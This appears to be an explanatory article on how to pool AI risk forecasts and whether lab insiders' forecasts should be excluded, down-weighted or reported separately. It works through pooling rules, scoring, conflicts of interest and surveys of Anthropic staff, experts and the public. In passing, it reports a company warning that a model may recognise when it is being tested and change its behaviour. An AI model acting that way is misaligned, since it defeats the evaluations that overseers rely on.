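# Excluding or Down-Weighting Insiders in Pooled AI Risk Forecasts

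## What does it mean to exclude or down-weight insiders in a pooled AI risk forecast?

A pooled forecast is a single probability computed from several people's forecasts of the same event. Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from the public, considers pooling most useful for complex problems and for cases with too little data to build an explicit model. AI risks fit that description. Nobody has a long record of comparable events from which to calculate when an AI model will be able to break into a defended computer network unaided, or how much damage would follow.

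Some of the people best placed to forecast AI risk are employed by the companies that build the models. A lab insider is a current employee or leader of a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time). An outsider is a forecaster with no employment or financial tie to any such company. Under these definitions, former staff who still hold shares are neither insiders nor outsiders.

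Insiders have seen evidence that outsiders have not, and they also gain or lose by the number that gets published. The organiser of a pool can respond in four ways:

- Exclusion gives the insiders' forecasts zero weight.
- Down-weighting keeps their forecasts in the pool but counts each for less than an outsider's.
- Track-record weighting ignores employment and sets each person's weight by accuracy on questions already settled.
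- Separate reporting publishes one figure for insiders and one for outsiders, instead of or beside a combined figure.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the weight given to insiders. Ten people estimate the probability that a company's next model will pass a stated danger threshold by the end of next year. Six outsiders answer 10, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Four insiders answer 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. A government agency has announced that it will require extra safeguards if the pooled figure reaches 33 percent. An agency can set such a trigger by comparing costs, since a precaution that costs a third as much as the loss it would avert is worth taking once the chance of that loss exceeds one in three.

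### Three ways to combine the numbers

The mean of the ten forecasts is 39.5 percent. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) calls this kind of average the linear pool and notes that it often outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data.

The median is the middle value, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of forecasts is even. Here it is 35 percent. It does not depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are. If the insider at 80 percent moved to 99, the median would not change, although the mean would rise by almost two points. The median can jump, though, when people join or leave. If that insider is removed, the median of the remaining nine forecasts is 30 percent, and the agency does nothing.

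Forecasting platforms pool forecasts in different ways. Metaculus shows a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, shows the mean of the most recent 40 percent of forecasts. It used the median until August 2022, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

The third method averages log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 80 percent has about +1.39, and 20 percent has about −1.39. The organiser converts each forecast to log-odds, takes the mean, and converts that mean back to a probability. For the ten forecasts, this gives 37.0 percent.

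The three methods give similar answers in the middle of the scale but diverge near zero. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 20 percent and an insider, who has seen test results, puts it at 1 percent. The mean is 10.5 percent and the log-odds average is 4.8 percent. If stronger evidence led the insider to forecast 0.1 percent instead, the mean would barely move, to about 10.1 percent, while the log-odds average would fall to 1.6 percent. Averaging log-odds therefore keeps more of what a confident, well-informed minority knows, but it also adds more error when a confident minority is wrong. According to Neyman, who cites a 2014 comparison by Satopää and colleagues, it has typically done better than the linear pool on real-world data.

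The correct pooling rule depends on how the forecasts are related. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule recovers the true probability. The mean is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which can hold. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a similar situation, in which one expert says 1 percent, another says 10 percent, and the listener has no idea which to trust. The mean is then 5.5 percent, while the log-odds average is 3.2 percent.

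Tammet and colleagues show that averaging log-odds gives the exact answer when forecasters share the same evidence. If each has independent evidence, any average is too moderate. Neyman illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each see one toss land heads and correctly put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. The right combined answer is also two thirds if they watched the same toss, but three quarters if they watched different tosses, because together they have seen two heads.

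A pool of insiders and outsiders includes both situations, and no single formula fits both at once. Four insiders who have read the same internal test report are closer to four people watching one toss, so their agreement adds little to any one of their reports. But an insider and an outsider who have studied different things are closer to the two-toss case.

### When a question resolves, and how to score it

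A question resolves when its outcome is known and someone with the authority records it. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous (when nobody can establish what happened) or Annulled (when one of its key assumptions failed). Forecasters get no score if it resolves as Ambiguous or Annulled.

Forecasting questions about danger thresholds are hard to resolve because the evidence is often held inside the AI company. For example, Anthropic concluded that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers at the company. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests. If a forecasting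 question had asked whether Anthropic would declare that threshold passed, insiders' opinions would largely have determined the answer, even if all the forecasters had been outsiders.

The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was once the question has resolved Yes or No. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. If the model in the example passes the threshold, the insider who said 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the outsider who said 10 percent scores 0.81. If it does not pass, they score 0.64 and 0.01, respectively. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

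One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five. Measuring accuracy requires averaging over many questions.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 20 percent chance can expect a score of 0.16 by stating 20 percent, 0.20 by stating zero and 0.25 by stating 50 percent. Lower scores are better, and stating the true belief gives the lowest expected score. This assumes that the forecaster cares about the score, but someone with a large stake in the published number may care more about that number.

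### The four treatments applied to the ten forecasts

| Weight of each insider (an outsider counts as 1) | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone equal) | 39.5% | 35% | 37.0% |
| 1/2 | 33.1% | 25% | 30.4% |
| 1/4 | 28.6% | 20% | 26.1% |
| 0 (exclusion) | 22.5% | 20% | 21.0% |

With equal weights, the agency acts under all three pooling rules. If insiders are excluded or given a quarter of an outsider's weight, it does not act under any of them. At half weight, the decision depends on the pooling rule, because the mean is slightly above the trigger and the other two figures are below it. When each insider counts for a quarter, the weighted median is 20 percent, the same as when insiders are excluded, so keeping them in the pool at that weight would not change the median.

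In Tammet and colleagues' account of the mean, a group's share of the total weight is the probability that its picture of the situation is right. Equal weights give the four insiders a 40 percent share, and quarter weights give them about 14 percent. The mean reaches 33 percent when their share is just under 25 percent, so an agency that reads the weights this way should act if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the insiders have the better picture. The right share depends on how much the insiders know and how much error they have in common.

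Track-record weighting needs a history of resolved questions. One simple scheme weights each person in inverse proportion to their average Brier score. If the insiders had averaged 0.20 on past questions and the outsiders 0.10, each insider would count half as much as an outsider and the mean would be 33.1 percent. If the records were swapped, each insider would count twice as much as an outsider and the mean would be 46.8 percent.

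Reporting the groups separately would show the agency a median of 20 percent for the outsiders and 65 percent for the insiders, on opposite sides of its trigger. The agency would then have to decide whom to believe. In a combined pool, the organiser makes that decision before publication, often without announcing it.

The gap between insiders and outsiders in this example is invented. Whether real insiders give higher forecasts than outsiders is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what is being forecast.

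### What insiders know

Private information means unpublished facts known inside a laboratory. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which lists private information the companies hold: what their systems can and cannot do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely various kinds of harm are. The signatories added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

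Much of this information comes from early access to models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release. For example, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describe an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition when its release was still months away.

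Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a system it called Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider who made a forecast in the weeks before that disclosure had outdated information about which models existed.

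The advantage has limits. An OpenAI employee knows no more than an outsider about an unreleased Anthropic model, unless someone at Anthropic has shared information. Even people with access to a model may not be able to assess it clearly. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

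### What insiders stand to gain or lose

Insiders' financial interests are the easiest to see. Many laboratory employees hold equity, whose value depends on how investors, customers and regulators regard the company. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad promises not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by leaving without signing, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. The case also shows that former staff need a category of their own, because they can keep both a financial stake in a laboratory and a legal reason to stay quiet about it.

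Insiders also have careers to protect. Some signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that they feared retaliation, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. Insiders have an interest in regulation as well, since stricter rules can slow their company's work or raise its costs. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that researchers and executives whose livelihoods depend on unregulated development cannot judge its dangers impartially, and that any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest. Other motives are not financial, such as pride in an employer's standing and loyalty to its mission.

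These interests push forecasts in different directions. A high forecast of capability makes the company's technology look good and may help it raise money, while a low forecast of harm helps it avoid regulation. An employee who joined a laboratory out of concern about AI danger may be inclined to forecast both high capability and high harm, and so may one whose company would benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. In the ten-person example, the insiders' high figures might reflect private test results, enthusiasm for their own product or sincere alarm, and readers cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

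An interest held by a whole group can produce shared bias in either direction. Shared bias is an error common to all members, so it does not shrink as more of them join the pool. Metaculus likewise says that the wisdom of crowds works because individual errors balance out, provided that the whole group is not biased in the same way. If every insider overstates a probability by 20 points, the average of four hundred insiders' forecasts is also 20 points too high.

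Down-weighting insiders does not correct biases that outsiders share with them. *AI Risk Skepticism* says that most people, including AI researchers, tend to be optimistic about their own exposure to danger and to interpret new information as support for what they already think.

### Capability, harm and catastrophe

The example asked whether a model would have a certain capability by a certain date. Private information helps most on questions like this. Many of them resolve within months or a few years, and organisers can then compare insiders' forecasts with what happened.

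A forecast of harm given capability estimates how much damage would follow if a model had a particular capability. The damage depends on attackers, defences, laws and luck, and an AI laboratory employee may know little about these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a shortage of people with expertise in both AI development and the areas where harm would occur. The workshop's participants considered professional forecasters as a partial substitute for domain experts, but doubted that general forecasting skill would carry over to such technical and novel questions.

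*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which each expert first works alone, estimating every parameter of a risk model separately for each level of AI capability. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree. Because the estimates are tied to capability levels, an expert who expects rapid progress and one who expects slow progress can still give the same estimate of the damage at a given level. If insiders take part in the discussion, dropping their estimates afterwards may not remove their influence, because their arguments may already have changed the other experts' estimates.

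An organiser who separates the two questions can keep insiders at full weight on capability, which they know most about, and exclude them from the harm estimate, where their employer has most to lose from a high number. Suppose the probability of serious harm is 10 percent if the model passes the threshold. The probability that the model both passes and causes such harm is then 2 percent using the outsiders' median for capability, 3.5 percent using the median of all ten, and 6.5 percent using the insiders' median. One drawback is that forecasts of harm given capability are harder to check. Metaculus, for example, annuls a conditional question if its condition is never met.

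Long-run catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, is harder still. Few such questions resolve in time to be useful, and knowing how next month's model performs reveals little about the end of the century. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cautions that its participants have no known special skill at forecasting, although it ranks them among the people best placed to make informed guesses. It also cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. If insiders and outsiders are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, the phrasing of a catastrophe question could change the pooled forecast more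 than any choice of weights. A Brier score would not reveal the error because there is no outcome to score against. For the same reason, anyone who wants to weight these forecasts by track record has to use the forecasters' record on other kinds of questions.

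## Do AI lab insiders forecast differently from outsiders, and why?

The ten-person example gave insiders much higher forecasts than outsiders. Surveys of real people show a wide gap between staff at one laboratory and the general public, but little difference between experts inside and outside the AI industry. Laboratory leaders are an exception, because their public predictions are well ahead of most experts' forecasts.

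The larger the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, the more it matters how a pool treats insiders. If the pool uses the mean, excluding insiders moves the result by their share of the pool multiplied by the gap between the two groups' averages. For example, if insiders make up a fifth of the pool and their average forecast is 30 points higher than outsiders', excluding them lowers the pooled figure by 6 points. If the gap is only 3 points, the figure falls by 0.6 points.

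### Industry staff and other experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its 339 experts include heavily cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy specialists and key technical staff at frontier AI companies. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with proven accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons.

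In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found no systematic differences between the answers of experts who were computer scientists, economists, industry professionals or policy professionals in the first three surveys. Any differences were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts.

The public expected much less progress in AI than experts did. The median expert thought AI would score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, while the median member of the public thought it would score 50 percent. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10 percent for the public.

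Experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81 percent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave a probability below 30 percent. It is therefore hard to predict an expert's forecast from their type of employer.

Leaders of AI laboratories, who are also insiders, have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel's average expert put only a 23 percent chance on the "rapid" scenario for 2030, which is closest to some of the leaders' claims, and a 28 percent chance on progress levelling off near its current level. But the leaders' public statements differ from survey answers, because a leader giving an interview chooses what to predict and how loosely to define it, and nobody scores the prediction afterwards. An organiser who excluded all insiders because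 of what their chief executives say would also lose technical staff who may forecast much as other experts do.

A second survey, on economics, points the same way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, about two dozen AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person put probabilities on three scenarios for AI in 2030 and forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario:

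- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

An ability counted only if AI could match humans on cost and reliability. The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

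Karger and colleagues concluded that the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement inside each group. In all five groups, including AI company employees, the median respondent expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent or so that government and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run. The average economist gave a 61.4 percent probability to moderate or rapid progress. Under the rapid scenario, the experts' growth forecast rose to around 4 percent (3.5 percent among economists).

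They also separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how it will affect growth, and illustrated the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not, or 4.4 percent overall. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it does not, or about 2.8 percent overall. If B adopted A's 40 percent and changed nothing else, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8 percent. About two thirds of the gap between them therefore comes from their views of how fast AI will progress.

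The real experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expected AI to progress at different rates. Private test results mainly help predict the pace of progress, so they would settle little of this disagreement.

Neither survey is strong evidence that insiders and outsiders forecast alike. The industry group in Karger and colleagues' survey was open to people who build frontier models and to people who make tools that apply them, but the latter are not lab insiders. The researchers sent 454 invitations to staff at leading model developers and 1,755 to staff at heavily funded AI companies, with some overlap between the lists. The final sample had 27 people, about one for every 80 invitations, compared with about one for every 24 among think-tank researchers. Industry staff who agree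 to fill in a long economics questionnaire may not be typical of their colleagues.

A group of 27 is also too small to reliably reveal a moderate gap. If forecasts within each group had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the averages of 27 industry staff and 38 superforecasters would have a standard error of about 6 points, and a real gap of 12 points would go undetected about half the time. Age also complicates the comparison, because almost nine in ten of the industry respondents were under 45, compared with about three in ten of the superforecasters.

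### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 16 October, found a far larger difference when it compared the company's employees with US adults. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted the answers to represent the country, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August.

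The table combines Sacher and colleagues' main findings with further results from two news reports, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a study as a professional would | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will carry out a study on its own by 2027 | about 90% | 38% |
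| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own work that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | over half | 5% (workers) |
| US unemployment in 2030 (4.2% at the time of the report) | most say above 12% | most workers say about 8% or less |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

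The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about what it will do next. TecnoAndroid reports that between 19 and 40 percent of US adults, depending on the task, think AI will never be able to do it. At Anthropic, no more than 2 percent think so for any task.

Several of these gaps look larger than the underlying disagreement. The percentages for a Nobel-level discovery are the shares of people who expect one, not the average probability they give it. If every employee put the chance at 60 percent and every other adult put it at 40 percent, such a poll would show 100 percent of employees and 0 percent of other adults expecting the discovery. An organiser who pools probabilities would see a gap of only 20 points.

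When respondents are asked about their own work, their answers also depend on their jobs. A programmer who says 75 percent and a plumber who says 10 percent may both be right, and they may agree about AI. IT之家 notes that ordinary US workers are more likely than Anthropic staff to do manual or service jobs, and that workers in skilled trades, production and transport gave some of the lowest estimates.

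Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by entering people's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, so nobody in the study directly forecast growth of 17.1 percent. According to a Korean-language digest of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the groups. The model seems to raise the figures for everyone. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median answer was 2.5 percent, less than half the 5.4 percent that the model derived from the public's answers. Some of that difference may reflect the months between the two surveys, but private information and company shares cannot explain it, because most members of the public have neither.

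The study also compares insiders with the public, not with outside experts. LEAP found that experts expect faster progress than the public does, so part of the gap would probably remain if university researchers replaced Anthropic's staff. TecnoAndroid reports a closer comparison, with US workers in computing, engineering and science. They thought AI could do 33 percent of their work by 2030, and those among them who regularly use AI said 40 percent. The regular users' figure is about a quarter of the way from the average worker's 28 percent to Anthropic's 75 percent. However, these users are not expert forecasters, and their jobs differ from those at an AI laboratory.

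Anthropic published the study and chose the questions for its own employees. It also sells AI models, so it benefits when people expect its products to improve. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, said one reason for publishing was that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens inside it may show what is coming elsewhere. That may be true of how people work, but it does not make the employees' forecasts for 2030 accurate.

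### Private information, interest or self-selection?

Insiders might expect faster progress because they know more, because they gain from predicting it, or because people who already expected fast progress are the ones who apply for jobs at AI labs. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

If private information were the cause, the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts should be widest for near-term events. An employee who has used a model months before its release has an advantage in forecasting what AI will do next year, but a smaller one for 2030. The gap should also be larger for forecasts about the employee's own company than about its rivals, and it should shrink when the company publishes its results.

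IT之家 reports that Anthropic staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models. TecnoAndroid doubts that this access explains the gap, since it should also have affected the answers about what AI can do now, and those answers were nearly the same. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because an employee could reasonably take a question about current AI to mean publicly available models. Knowledge of unreleased models would then affect the answers for 2027, where the gap appears.

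Early access explains the answers for 2030 less well. The gap for a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is about as wide as the gap for an independent study by 2027, although any advantage from early access should have faded by then. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough test. Access to next year's model also does little to explain why so few employees, compared with the public, think AI will never do certain tasks.

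Experience with publicly available AI products, rather than private knowledge, may account for part of the gap between insiders and outsiders. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56 percent thought it would be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28 percent of people who had never tried these tools and 96 percent of Anthropic staff. However, people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to use it.

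Public opinion is also changing. NDTV reports that in a September poll of 7,613 adults, 44 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39 percent in August. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to produce a five-point rise.

If self-interest explained the difference, employees with more equity should expect faster progress than colleagues with less. Insiders' forecasts should also be more favourable to their company when made in public than when made anonymously, and more favourable about its own products than about its rivals'. The gap between lab leaders' public claims and the panel's forecasts is consistent with self-interest, but it has other possible explanations. Leaders may know more than their staff, and people who run AI companies are likely to have believed in fast progress from the start.

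Self-interest alone does not easily explain the unemployment answers. Most Anthropic staff expected US unemployment above 12 percent in 2030, nearly three times its current level. That prediction could bring stricter regulation, and it makes AI look bad to workers. But 95 percent of staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year. Both answers could be sincere, because staff have seen their company grow while hiring a much smaller share of junior technical workers as AI agents take over more of the work.

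If self-selection were the cause, new employees would arrive with these views, so the gap would be about as wide for recent recruits as for people with years of access to unreleased models. It would also extend to subjects on which working at a lab provides no special knowledge, and it would persist after people left. The near-absence of "never" answers at Anthropic fits self-selection, since someone who believes that AI will never do research has little reason to join a company trying to build AI that can.

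Colleagues can then reinforce what they already have in common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, and most of his staff now give forecasts that broadly match his. They may have reached this view independently or taken it from him. If they took it from him, their more than a thousand answers provide much less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

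Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among staff and US workers. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about what AI will be able to do, not about how the labour market works. Private information and self-selection can both explain this. A general tendency to present the company's future favourably explains it less well, because it would have given staff a reason to predict capable AI without job losses.

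Unreleased models are therefore unlikely to explain the whole Anthropic gap. Self-selection and heavy everyday use of AI probably explain a good part of it. The effect of financial interest is the hardest to judge, because the poll does not compare employees by how much they have at stake. All three of these explanations also predict a gap between industry staff and other experts, but the two expert surveys did not find one. Perhaps the effects are small among people who study AI for a living, wherever they work. Industry respondents in those surveys may also differ from typical laboratory staff, or Anthropic's employees may differ from those of other laboratories.

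A better test would ask recent recruits, longer-serving staff, former staff and outside experts to give probabilities for the same questions in the same week. If recruits already forecast like their senior colleagues, self-selection would be the more likely cause. If their forecasts rose after they gained access to internal models, private information would be the more likely cause, although the influence of new colleagues could also explain the change.

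### Which way would a bias run?

An organiser who knew that insiders overstate a probability by 10 points could subtract 10 points and still use the insiders' knowledge. But if insiders actually understate the probability, subtracting makes the forecast worse. Suppose the correct probability is 40 percent and insiders say 30. An organiser who assumes they are exaggerating by 10 points lowers the forecast to 20, which doubles the error.

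It is hard to establish which way insiders lean, because they have motives to lean in either direction and people who work on AI differ even on a single subject such as jobs. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73 percent of AI experts thought AI would be good for jobs, compared with 23 percent of US adults. Pew's experts were authors and presenters at AI conferences, a group not limited to lab employees, and the question differed from Anthropic's. Even so, Pew's experts were more optimistic than the public about work, while the insiders in Anthropic's survey were more pessimistic.

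Company documents also mix promises with warnings. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic says AI could change the world economy more deeply than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. It also warns investors that a model may recognise when it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, according to iDNES.cz's *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu*. The promise helps to sell shares, and although the warning may be sincere, companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves against lawsuits.

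Anthropic's conduct is open to opposite readings too. Nathan Calvin, who criticised the company over a draft AI bill it had shared with Congress, listed actions that made it look like a company in a race, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a safety policy that no longer commits Anthropic to slow down on its own. Amodei replied with decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Amodei himself pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, so an insider's support for regulation doesn't show which way their forecasts lean either.

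Opposite biases cancel in a pooled forecast only if different insiders have them, and a bias that all insiders share remains. For example, if half the insiders overstate a probability by 10 points to attract investors and the other half understate it by 10 points to avoid regulation, their average is correct.

The same insider can also overstate capability and understate harm, for example if their company wants both investment and light regulation. Suppose the correct probability that a model gains a dangerous ability is 50 percent, and the correct probability of serious harm if it does is 20 percent, which makes 10 percent for both together. The insider says 70 percent for the ability and 14 percent for the harm, which makes 9.8 percent. The combined forecast looks accurate although both of its parts are wrong. If the organiser then corrected only the capability forecast, the combined figure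 would fall to 7 percent, further from the truth.

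## Have insiders' forecasts been more accurate?

Comparing past forecasts with what happened can show which way insiders lean. From 2024 to 2026, leaders of AI companies correctly expected fast progress but tended to give dates that were too early, while most other forecasters expected too little progress. These comparisons mainly cover AI's capabilities and revenue, include almost nothing about harm, and do not report results separately for ordinary laboratory staff.

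Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were mostly the only ones too optimistic, and Todd thinks only by a little. His rule of thumb is that anything they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

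That margin is wide relative to the forecast, because 18 months is three times six months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, an event that a leader expected in five years could take fifteen. If leaders were instead never more than a year late, their five-year forecasts would be very useful. Eighteen months of evidence is not enough to tell whether the truth is closer to a constant ratio or a one-year limit.

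Todd is not a neutral judge, because he is a member of the LEAP panel and is assessing his own forecasts along with everyone else's. In March 2025 he also published an article arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. A finding of fast progress supports that argument. However, he does report his own failures. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027, and AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take years.

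### Checking the main cases

The table compares forecasts with outcomes on the measures Todd uses. The AI Digest respondents are 421 people who answered a public survey about AI progress in 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest respondents) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts), 23% (Todd) | At least 33% |
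| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public), 6 (Todd) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest respondents) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath result for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses the AI Digest survey. That result is consistent with Todd's figure of 40 percent. If his figure of 94 percent for September 2026 is also right, AI has already passed the 75 percent that LEAP's median expert expected by 2030.

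But the survey's median respondent was almost exactly right about progress in mathematics in 2025, and expected a higher score by the end of that year than Todd later expected by the end of 2026. On four other benchmarks, the respondents were close on one, too low on two and too high on one. Most came to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, so they are not purely a sample of outsiders.

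LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median expert expected a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53 percent for the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the experts' forecast for 2026. They may differ from each other because the benchmark's problems change over time.

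This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems, so they were off by about three. The commenter adds that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

METR's 80 percent time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours as of 20 April 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of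 the year and just below the medians for experts and superforecasters.

On this question, superforecasters predicted progress at least as fast as experts did. They also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert forecast. Todd's ranking of the groups is therefore an average, and an organiser should not assume it holds for every question.

Revenue produced some of the largest errors. The AI Digest respondents expected annualised revenue (a company's current rate of income expressed as a yearly total) to be about half the true figure for 2025. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, but many respondents expected it to double or triple, so even the updated starting point would have led them to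 no more than about $19 billion.

*AI 2027*, a scenario with former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, was more accurate than most forecasts. Todd estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. But even this scenario projected only $38 billion of annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Kokotajlo's record is weak evidence about current employees, but it suggests that someone without current access to an AI laboratory can forecast AI progress well.

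### Did outsiders lack private information?

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from the LiveCodeBench Pro result that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. This result does not show that insiders would have done better. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when it began, and the results for these questions do not list their forecasts separately.

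Todd's account of his own errors suggests that outsiders could have avoided many of them with public information. In early 2025, forecasters could see that progress had sped up during 2024 but did not know whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old and new trends, and the new one continued.

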